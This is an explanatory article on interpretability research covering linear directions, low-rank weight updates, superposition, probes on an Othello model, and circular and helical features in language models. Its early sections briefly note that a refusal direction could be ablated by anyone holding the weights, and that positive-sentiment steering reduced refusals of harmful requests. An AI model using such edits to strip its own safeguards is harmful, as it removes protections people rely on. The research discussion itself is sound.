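# Where low-rank and linear assumptions break down in model internals

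## What it means to call a model's internals linear or low-rank

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and applies a few simple nonlinear functions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A large model has billions of weights, which are set by training, and no engineer decides which ones handle grammar and which respond to a dangerous request. Interpretability research tries to work out afterwards which weights do what.

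Much of the field relies on two simplifying assumptions. The linear assumption is that a concept, such as whether a statement is true, corresponds to a single direction in the space of a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The low-rank assumption is that when fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) changes a weight matrix, the change has far fewer independent rows or columns than a matrix of that size could have.

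Both assumptions, if true, would make models easier to control. If a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests were represented by a single direction, a safety team could monitor it with one dot product, and anyone with a copy of the weights could remove it almost as easily.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers mostly study activations in the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the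 stream after layer $\ell$ as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of layer $k$'s attention step, which moves information between tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron, which works on each token separately.

A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space. Researchers take it to stand for a concept or behaviour. In a two-dimensional example, the activation is $x = (3, 4)$ and the direction is $r = (1, 0)$.

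- To read $x$ along $r$, multiply matching entries and add: $3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 = 3$.
- To steer, change the activation while the model runs, usually by adding a vector. Adding $2r$ gives $(5, 4)$.
- To ablate $r$, subtract the part of $x$ that lies along it: $x - 3r = (0, 4)$.

These edits leave the 4 unchanged, which makes them look more selective than such edits usually are. Suppose a different concept lies along $s = (0.6, 0.8)$, also of length 1 but not at a right angle to $r$. The reading along $s$ starts at 5. Steering with $2r$ raises it to 6.2, and ablating $r$ lowers it to 3.2, even though neither edit was meant to affect that concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites a real case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

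Overlap like this may be normal. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features (their word for the properties of an input that a network represents) in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon, although they interfered with one another. They call this superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. Barez and colleagues point out that it is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way.

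When one direction is not enough, researchers use a subspace, which is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of directions. Two directions along different lines span a plane. Ablating a subspace removes the part of the activation that lies in it.

Researchers find these directions in several ways. A difference-in-means direction is the average activation on one set of prompts, such as harmful requests, minus the average on a contrasting set. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label; it learns a direction and a threshold. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.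 The researcher then has to work out what each dictionary entry responds to.

### Three senses of rank

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix $W$ into a sum of very simple pieces:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece, or singular component, projects the input onto the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by a singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs that much of the direction $u_i$. The $v$'s are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u$'s, so the pieces don't overlap in what they take from the input or in what they add to the output.

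The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Its effective rank is the smallest number of components whose squared singular values add up to at least a chosen share of the total. A matrix with singular values 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has exact rank 4. The squares are 100, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so the first component holds 99.97% of the total. The effective rank is therefore 1 at a threshold of 99% but 4 at a threshold of 99.999%. An effective rank means very little if its threshold isn't reported.

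Neither number determines what the matrix does for the model. If an input lies entirely along $v_2$, the leading component of the example matrix outputs zero, and whatever the model does with that input depends on the 0.03% that an approximation would have discarded. Conversely, a matrix with four singular values of 10 has effective rank 4, but a particular behaviour might need only one of its components. Functional rank here means the smallest number of singular components that reproduces a given behaviour. Measuring it requires deleting components and running the model, and the result depends on which behaviour the experimenter tests and how closely they want it reproduced.

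Rank matters in practice largely because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes a weight matrix and trains a low-rank matrix that is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update has about 16.8 million parameters to train, while a rank-8 update has 65,536. Because LoRA caps the exact rank before training begins, a low-rank result is not evidence that unrestricted training would have stayed under the cap.

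A rank-one update also connects the low-rank and linear assumptions. It has the form $\sigma u v^\top$, so it can only add a multiple of the fixed direction $u$ to the matrix's output. This amounts to steering along $u$ with a strength that depends on the input.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions. The version in *Toy Models of Superposition* gives each feature $i$ a direction $W_i$. When several features are present at strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

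Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, pointed out that people were using the same sentence to make two claims. One is that models represent all concepts as directions (the strong form), and the other is that they represent some concepts this way (the weak form). Smith thought the weak form was well supported, since probes and steering along single directions had worked for many concepts, but considered the strong form much more speculative. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion, treating the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings.

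The weak form has the opposite defect of being very hard to refute. If a concept clearly isn't a direction, a defender can always reply that it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. In one of their examples, GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one test of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") and under 30% on a larger one. Another example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Its representation of the board looked nonlinear when linear probes had to tell black stones from white, which they did with 62–75% accuracy, but linear when they had to tell "my" stones from "yours", which they did with 99% accuracy.

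Researchers also use "direction" in weaker and stronger senses. The weakest definition in Braun's list requires only that activations along the direction correlate with the concept in some contexts. Stronger definitions require that the same direction work in every context, that the concept's strength increase steadily with the activation along the direction, or that changes along the direction not affect other concepts. When a direction meets only the weakest definition, a probe can succeed even though steering fails.

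Elhage and colleagues give one reason to expect models to store concepts along directions. An artificial neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a concept stored this way in one step, while a nonlinear code would take more. However, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding a vector to the stream changes the input of every later layer, and those layers respond nonlinearly. For example, a neuron in the next layer might compute the larger of 0 and $x_1 - 6$, where $x_1$ is the first number in the activation $(3, 4)$. Adding $2r$ raises that number to 5, and the neuron stays at 0. Adding $4r$ raises it to 7 and the neuron outputs 1, while adding $8r$ makes it output 5. The neuron's output doesn't change in proportion to the amount added, even though the addition in the residual stream is linear. Experiments show that additive edits often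 work anyway, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

### Three ways the assumption can fail

Some concepts need more than one dimension. A place on a map has a latitude and a longitude, and a single direction cannot represent both. The representation can still be linear, because a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction for each coordinate, is enough to recover the location. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists both coordinates among the concepts that researchers have found linearly represented in the open model families Llama 2 and Pythia.

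Curvature is a different problem, because the values of one concept may lie along a curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a concept manifold. In some language models, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle. The coordinates of seven points spaced equally around a circle of radius 1 form a matrix with seven rows and two columns. Its two singular values are equal, so the best single component captures only 50% of the sum of squared coordinates, and the points need two linear dimensions.

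If a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, a straight line can still separate any one day from the other six. Along the direction that points at Monday, Monday has a value of 1, its two neighbours have 0.62, and the other four days are below zero. A threshold of 0.8 therefore isolates Monday, and the same method works for every other day. Seven linear probes would each score 100%, and someone who looked only at the scores could easily conclude that the model has seven unrelated day-of-the-week directions. The scores would not show that the days form a circle or that most of the plane is empty. For example, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, well inside the circle, where there is no day.

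How linear a representation looks depends on what the readout has to do. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes separating the cases from reading off a value. Separation requires only that every "yes" case reads higher along some direction than every "no" case, while reading off the value requires a linear formula that returns it with small error on every input. Monday can be separated from the other days, but its value can't be read off accurately, because the best linear formula for returning 1 on Monday and 0 on the other days is still off by 0.40 on at least one day.

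Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), drew a further distinction between features that are one-dimensional and features that behave linearly in the mathematical sense. For Olah, a curved feature can still count as linear if it adds to other features and if scaling a point on it changes only how intensely the feature is present. Each point on the curve then has its own direction, so a probe for one value chosen in advance can work. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if features didn't add and scale in this way.

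In the worst case, no linear readout can recover a concept. Suppose an activation stores two yes-or-no facts as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1), and the concept is whether exactly one of them is true. A linear readout has the form $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$, with a positive value meaning "yes". If it is correctly positive at both (0, 1) and (1, 0), those two values have a positive sum, $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$. The values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum, so at least one of them must also be positive, which is wrong. A small nonlinear classifier could still recover the concept, because the activation contains all the information needed. Real networks can depart from straight directions in other ways. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one step at a time, that encodes a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion.

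### Readable and used

All of this concerns what someone can recover from an activation, which may differ from what the model uses. In the earlier example of $x = (3, 4)$, the later layers might compute the output from the first number alone, while the second tracks whether the prompt is in French. A probe on the second number would then detect French perfectly, even though ablating that number would not change the output.

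Lee and colleagues call these two things representation formation and representation use, and argue that the literature repeatedly conflates them. Probes give evidence about formation, but evidence of use requires an intervention, in which researchers predict how changing an activation should change the output, then make the change and check. Engels, Michaud and colleagues did this for circular representations in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They moved a model's activations around the circle during modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face), and the output changed as predicted.

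Probes can mislead even about what information can be read from a model's activations. A probe with enough capacity may learn the labelling task on its own, in which case its accuracy reflects its training more than the activations. A linear probe can also miss information that is present. In one study that Lee and colleagues discuss, a nonlinear probe recovered sentences' grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

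If adding a direction makes a model refuse and ablating it makes the model comply, the direction has a causal effect on refusal, but these interventions don't show that it is the only cause. Barez and colleagues use this case to caution that a model may encode refusal across many layers and components, and that other structures with the same influence, including curved ones, may remain undiscovered.

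## When a single direction captures a concept

### Black and white, mine and yours

One of the best-documented linear representations, found in a model trained on the board game Othello, first looked like a counterexample. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs trapped between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to continue transcripts of Othello games. It has 8 layers, a 512-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model was given neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

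Li and colleagues then trained probes to label every square black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes mislabeled at least 20% of the squares at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% they mislabeled on an untrained network. A small neural network used as a probe reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

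In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" for the discs of the player whose turn it is and "yours" for the opponent's discs.

| Probe and labels | Accuracy at worst layer | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
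| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed at random between black and white on the rest would score about 76%. The linear probes scored 75%, so they had apparently learned which squares held a disc and almost nothing about its colour.

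This is the "exactly one of two facts" problem from the previous section. Black plays the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones, so a disc is black if either it is "mine" or the move number is even, but not both. If the model stores those two facts along separate directions, no linear readout can combine them into a colour, although a nonlinear probe can. On odd-numbered moves alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear readout can recover the colour.

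Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they changed the owner of one disc by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than the 0.12 left by Li and colleagues' more complicated editing method. Adding an "empty" vector to erase a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

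The directions don't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board, so it may have a second way of finding moves when few empty squares are left. In the best-known replication, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy on an unsupervised test. That conclusion concerns whether the models represent the board and doesn't settle whether the representation is linear.

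Nanda and colleagues concluded that the labels that seem natural to a person may not be the ones a model has learned. Their example is a neuron in a physics model whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it also represents squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity. But redefining a concept until a linear probe works is another of the moves that make the weak form of the hypothesis so hard to refute.

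### A version of the claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues turn their demand for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset into a definition that closes off this escape. Researchers must fix all four in advance, as $M$, $l$, $f$ and $D$ (a distribution of inputs), along with a loss $\ell_f$ that scores mistakes and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Write $h_l(x)$ for the activation at layer $l$ on input $x$, and $y_f(x)$ for the correct value of the concept. The concept is linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

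$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell_f\big(W h_l(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The average loss of the best linear readout must be within the tolerance. This condition covers only formation, so the definition adds the intervention test from the previous section to cover use.

Take the Othello model at its best layer, count each mislabelled square as a loss of 1, and set the tolerance at 1%. "Mine, yours or empty" passes, and "black, white or empty" fails at every layer. If $D$ contains only odd-numbered moves, however, black and white pass too. The model's activations are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the dataset as much as on the model. (Probes that pass on one dataset and fail on the next are the subject of a later section.)

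The definition still leaves much to the researcher's judgement. With a tolerance of 30%, black and white would meet it on all moves. Rare concepts can also meet it trivially. If a concept is present in 0.5% of texts, a readout that always outputs "no" has a loss of 0.5% and meets a 1% tolerance with $W = 0$. Using the definition therefore requires comparing the readout with a constant guess. And because $W$ can have many rows, a concept can be linearly represented without being represented by one direction.

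### Facts that appear often in training

Facts are useful for studying what makes a representation linear because researchers can count how often each one appears in the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) does this for 25 kinds of factual relation, such as that between a country and its capital.

Their test uses a linear relational embedding. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the activation for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and $o$ the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. Call their combined effect $F(s, c) = o$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. The method replaces all of it with one matrix and one vector:

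$$F(s, c) \approx W s + b, \qquad W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\left[F(s, c) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\, s\right]$$

The derivative $\partial F / \partial s$ is a matrix that records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Merullo and colleagues averaged over eight examples of a relation, then tested whether the same $W$ and $b$ worked for the relation's other examples. Their main score, causality, is the share of cases in which using the map to edit the subject's activation made the model give a different example's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.

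This is a looser kind of linearity than a single direction. If every capital were its country plus one fixed vector, adding $b$ would be enough and $W$ would be unnecessary. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which introduced this way of fitting the map to language models, tested that simpler version as a baseline, and it performed poorly.

Merullo and colleagues studied two sizes of OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, and the older GPT-J. They searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text and counted, at eight points during training, how often each subject had appeared in the same training sequence as its object. The average count for a relation correlated strongly with its causality score ($r = 0.82$). Counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59) correlated less strongly. Average causality passed 0.9 once pairs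 had appeared together about 1,000 times in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. How early in training a relation reached the threshold made no difference.

Lee and colleagues give country and capital as the typical frequent relation, and company and chief executive as the typical rare one. Models can still learn facts from rare relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet in the 2023 paper no linear method matched the model's predictions more than 6% of the time. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, but the causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. The models must recall these facts in some way that one linear map does not capture.

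Merullo and colleagues also tried to infer word counts from the linearity scores. A predictor fitted on OLMo estimated how often an object appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only GPT-J's output probabilities. Individual estimates could be far off. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but the predicted count was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

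These results don't show that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would require training models on altered data, which Merullo and colleagues considered too expensive. Frequent relations may also differ from rare ones in other ways that affect linearity. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation fell to 0.42, perhaps because how often two words appear together is a poor measure of how often such a fact is mentioned.

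### Theory about the last layer, evidence from the middle

There is also a mathematical argument for expecting directions, but it applies to one layer. At the end of a language model, the score of each possible next token is the dot product of the final activation $h$ with that token's output vector $u$. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. When comparing two tokens, the total cancels:

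$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

So the direction $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$ exactly measures the model's preference between the two words, whatever the training data. Other pairs, such as "actress" and "actor", may not share that direction. Lee and colleagues credit two theoretical papers from 2024 with formalising when pairs share a direction and showing that the usual training objective encourages this. Both papers start from this formula, so their guarantees apply only to the last layer.

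Experiments find the clearest linear structure around the middle of the network. According to the survey, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Readouts of time and place stop improving about halfway through. A study of six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, found that both probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. The clearest nonlinear structures, such as spirals, have mostly turned up in the last layer, where the theory gives the least reason to expect them.

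Lee and colleagues treat this as an open problem. Part of the mismatch may arise because the theory is about contrasts between possible next words, while the experiments are mostly about properties of the text, such as its political slant. The two don't contradict each other, but a paper that cites the theory to justify a probe at layer 15 relies on a result about a different layer, and probably about a different kind of concept.

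Newer theory describes how directions form during training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from that for red squares gives one "shape" vector, and doing the same with the blue ones gives another. Their score $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. At $\alpha = 1$ a single direction captures shape in both colours. For a simple network without nonlinearities, they proved that training ends at

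$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

where $\nu$ is the strength of the "exactly one of two facts" pattern (here, red squares and blue circles against the rest) divided by the strength of shape itself, in the inputs ($\nu_x$) and in the training targets ($\nu_y$). With $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.04$, $\alpha_\infty$ is 0.82. If either is zero, the alignment is perfect. That is the case when people write a clean label for each concept, but next-word prediction offers no such guarantee.

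The same theory predicts that alignment rises from layer to layer whenever it is higher in the targets than in the inputs. Alignment rose this way in DINOv3, a vision model. Language models whose best layer is in the middle fit this prediction less well, and Yang and colleagues tested their language model, Gemma 4, only at the final layer. Following the theory, they removed the nonlinearity from the last multi-layer perceptron. Alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tried (English to Spanish, for example), but probe accuracy on new examples rose by only about one percentage point.

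### How many concepts fit

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a model needs to hold a given number of concepts in superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng split the linear representation hypothesis into two parts. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of directions, $z_1 a_1 + \dots + z_m a_m$, where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $a_i$ is its representation vector. Linear accessibility means that each concept also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation gives $z_i$ with an error below $\varepsilon$.

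Suppose there are $m$ concepts, of which at most $k$ are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. If the decoder can be nonlinear, a classical result from signal processing shows that a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues proved that

$$d = O_\varepsilon\left(k^2 \log m\right) \text{ is enough, and } d = \Omega_\varepsilon\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right) \text{ is necessary}$$

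where $O_\varepsilon$ and $\Omega_\varepsilon$ mean "at most" and "at least" some constant times the expression, with a constant that depends on $\varepsilon$.

The $k^2$ comes from the worst case, in which up to $k$ other active concepts all shift a reading the same way. To keep the total error within $\varepsilon$, each can contribute at most about $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so keeping the overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ requires about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions.

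Garg and colleagues used a rank argument to prove that cleverer arrangements can't do much better. They put the dot product of every probe vector with every representation vector into an $m \times m$ table. Perfect readings would require a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which has rank $m$, but the table's rank can't exceed $d$. When $d$ is too small, some probe must overlap noticeably with at least $2k$ other concepts. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input that activates those $k$ concepts together makes that probe's reading wrong by more than $\varepsilon$.

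For a million concepts, the expressions (with natural logarithms and without their constants) come to:

| | 10 active | 20 active |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoding, enough: $k \ln(m/k)$ | 115 | 216 |
| Linear decoding, necessary: $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(m/k)$ | 500 | 1,445 |
| Linear decoding, enough: $k^2 \ln m$ | 1,382 | 5,526 |

These figures show how the requirements grow, but they are not neuron counts because they leave out constants. Doubling the number of active concepts roughly doubles the figure for nonlinear decoding and multiplies the figures for linear decoding by about three or four. Doubling the number of stored concepts to two million raises the figures in the last row by only 5%. So linear codes can store a very large number of concepts, but they need many more neurons when many concepts are active at once. Adding a threshold and an activation function such as ReLU to each probe,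 as in an artificial neuron, barely helps.

The proof that $k^2 \log m$ is enough also supplies a constant. For a million concepts, 10 of them active and an error below 0.5 (just enough to tell present from absent), it gives about 22,100 dimensions, which is towards the upper end for a large model's residual stream. But that many dimensions would guarantee this accuracy for every possible combination of 10 concepts, including combinations that no text would contain. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that about 1,530 dimensions are enough, without noise, if the directions are random and a 1% chance of failure on a given combination is acceptable. The requirement then grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $k^2$. Vompa's setting seems more relevant for predicting what an ordinary linear probe will find, though real concepts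 are not random directions.

Garg and colleagues also showed that a concept can have two different directions, one for writing it and one for reading it. In the previous section's example, one concept lay along $r = (1, 0)$ and another along $s = (0.6, 0.8)$, so a reading along $r$ picked up both. The probe vector $(1, -0.75)$ picks up only the first, since its dot product with $r$ is 1 and with $s$ is 0. But it would be a poor choice for steering, because adding it to an activation also changes the strength of the second concept. In extreme constructions, the two directions for one concept are almost at right angles. They have to line up only if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

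The theorem shows that an efficient linear code exists, but it doesn't show that training finds one. Nobody knows $m$ or $k$ for a real language model, so the bounds can't yet be checked against one. The bounds also rest on the assumption that activations are sums of fixed directions, which leaves out concepts that lie on curves. A model doesn't have to read every concept in a single linear step, either. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can decode nonlinearly over several steps. A model that does this could store concepts more densely than any linear probe could read them.

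## Concepts laid out on circles, spirals and curved surfaces

A fixed direction with varying strength suits a concept like "this text is in French" better than it suits the day of the week, because one day is not a stronger version of another. Engels and colleagues looked for features in language models that need more than one dimension. They first had to define how a two-dimensional feature differs from two separate one-dimensional features.

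### Features that cannot be split

In their definition, a feature is a function that assigns a vector to some of a model's inputs. It is reducible if someone can rotate and shift those vectors so that their coordinates split into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
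- The parts never occur together. Their example is the breed of a dog, with one axis for each breed: a poodle has a value of zero on the beagle axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues turned the two conditions into scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts (how much one reveals about the other) over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the data that lies close to zero along a direction, over all choices of direction and shift. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

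Seven equally common days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, do well on both measures. Whichever way the axes point, knowing one coordinate narrows the day down to one or two, so the coordinates share at least 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify the day. A straight line can pass through at most two of the seven points, so the mixture index is about 29%. If seven equally common dog breeds each have their own axis instead, six in seven dogs have a value of zero on any given axis, so the index is at least 86%.

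### Days and months on a circle

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Training penalises an autoencoder more when it uses more dictionary entries at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many overlapping entries, each for a short stretch, instead of two perpendicular entries that would have to be active together. Engels and colleagues grouped entries that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. Days and months formed circles in calendar order in both models. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two indices.

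A circle makes calendar arithmetic easy. Put Monday at 0 degrees and each later day another 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees round. "Four days after Monday" is then a rotation by four steps, or 205.7 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos 205.7^\circ & -\sin 205.7^\circ\\ \sin 205.7^\circ & \cos 205.7^\circ\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.90\\-0.43\end{pmatrix}$$

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees, adding four days is a rotation of about 205.7 degrees. This rotation takes Monday to Friday. It takes Friday to 411.4 degrees, which is the same angle as 51.4 degrees, or Tuesday. On a straight line from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6, four days after Friday would be 8, and the model would need an extra step to subtract 7.

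Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether they use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a circle to the activations on the day's token, moved an activation to another day's point on it, and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. If the model reads the day from the circle, it should answer as though the prompt had named the other day. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as copying in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day.

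They also moved Mistral's activations to points that don't correspond to any day, varying both the angle and the distance from the centre. The answers indicated that the angle encodes the day. Times between days fell roughly where they would on a clock face, with "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. Finding a circle in a model therefore doesn't show that the model can compute with it. Engels and colleagues also found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

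### Numbers on a helix

These experiments show that Mistral and Llama read the day from a circle, but they don't show how the models add to it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) traced more of the computation for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums correctly.

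In GPT-J, the direction along which the activations for these numbers varied most was roughly a straight number line. The activations also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line with four circles, adding a period of 100 because numbers are written in base 10:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

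The matrix $C$, fitted to the data, maps these nine terms into activation space. With a single circle, the shape would be an ordinary helix, like a spring.

Each circle works like a dial. On the dial with period 10, adding 37 and 45 means starting at 7 and turning by 5 to reach 12, which is the same position as 2, the last digit of 82. On the dial with period 100, the sum is at 82, and a rough reading is enough to rule out 72 and 92, which also end in 2. For whole numbers, the dial with period 2 has only two positions and its sine term is always zero, so it reduces to an ordinary direction that separates odd from even numbers.

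Kantamneni and Tegmark describe four steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers:

1. The model represents each number as a helix on that number's own token.
2. A small set of attention heads (the separate units in each attention step), mostly in layers 9–14, copies both helices to the last token.
3. The multi-layer perceptrons in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The perceptrons in layers 19–27 turn that helix into a score for the answer's token.

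To test the first step, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with a fitted version of the right number's activation. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's score at the best layer. The principal components are the nine directions along which the activations vary most, and the polynomial has nine terms, $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$.

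| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix did better than the top nine principal components and recovered most of the effect of the whole activation. Ablating the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as ablating the whole activation. But the principal components did better on three of the other tasks, so GPT-J probably stores something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

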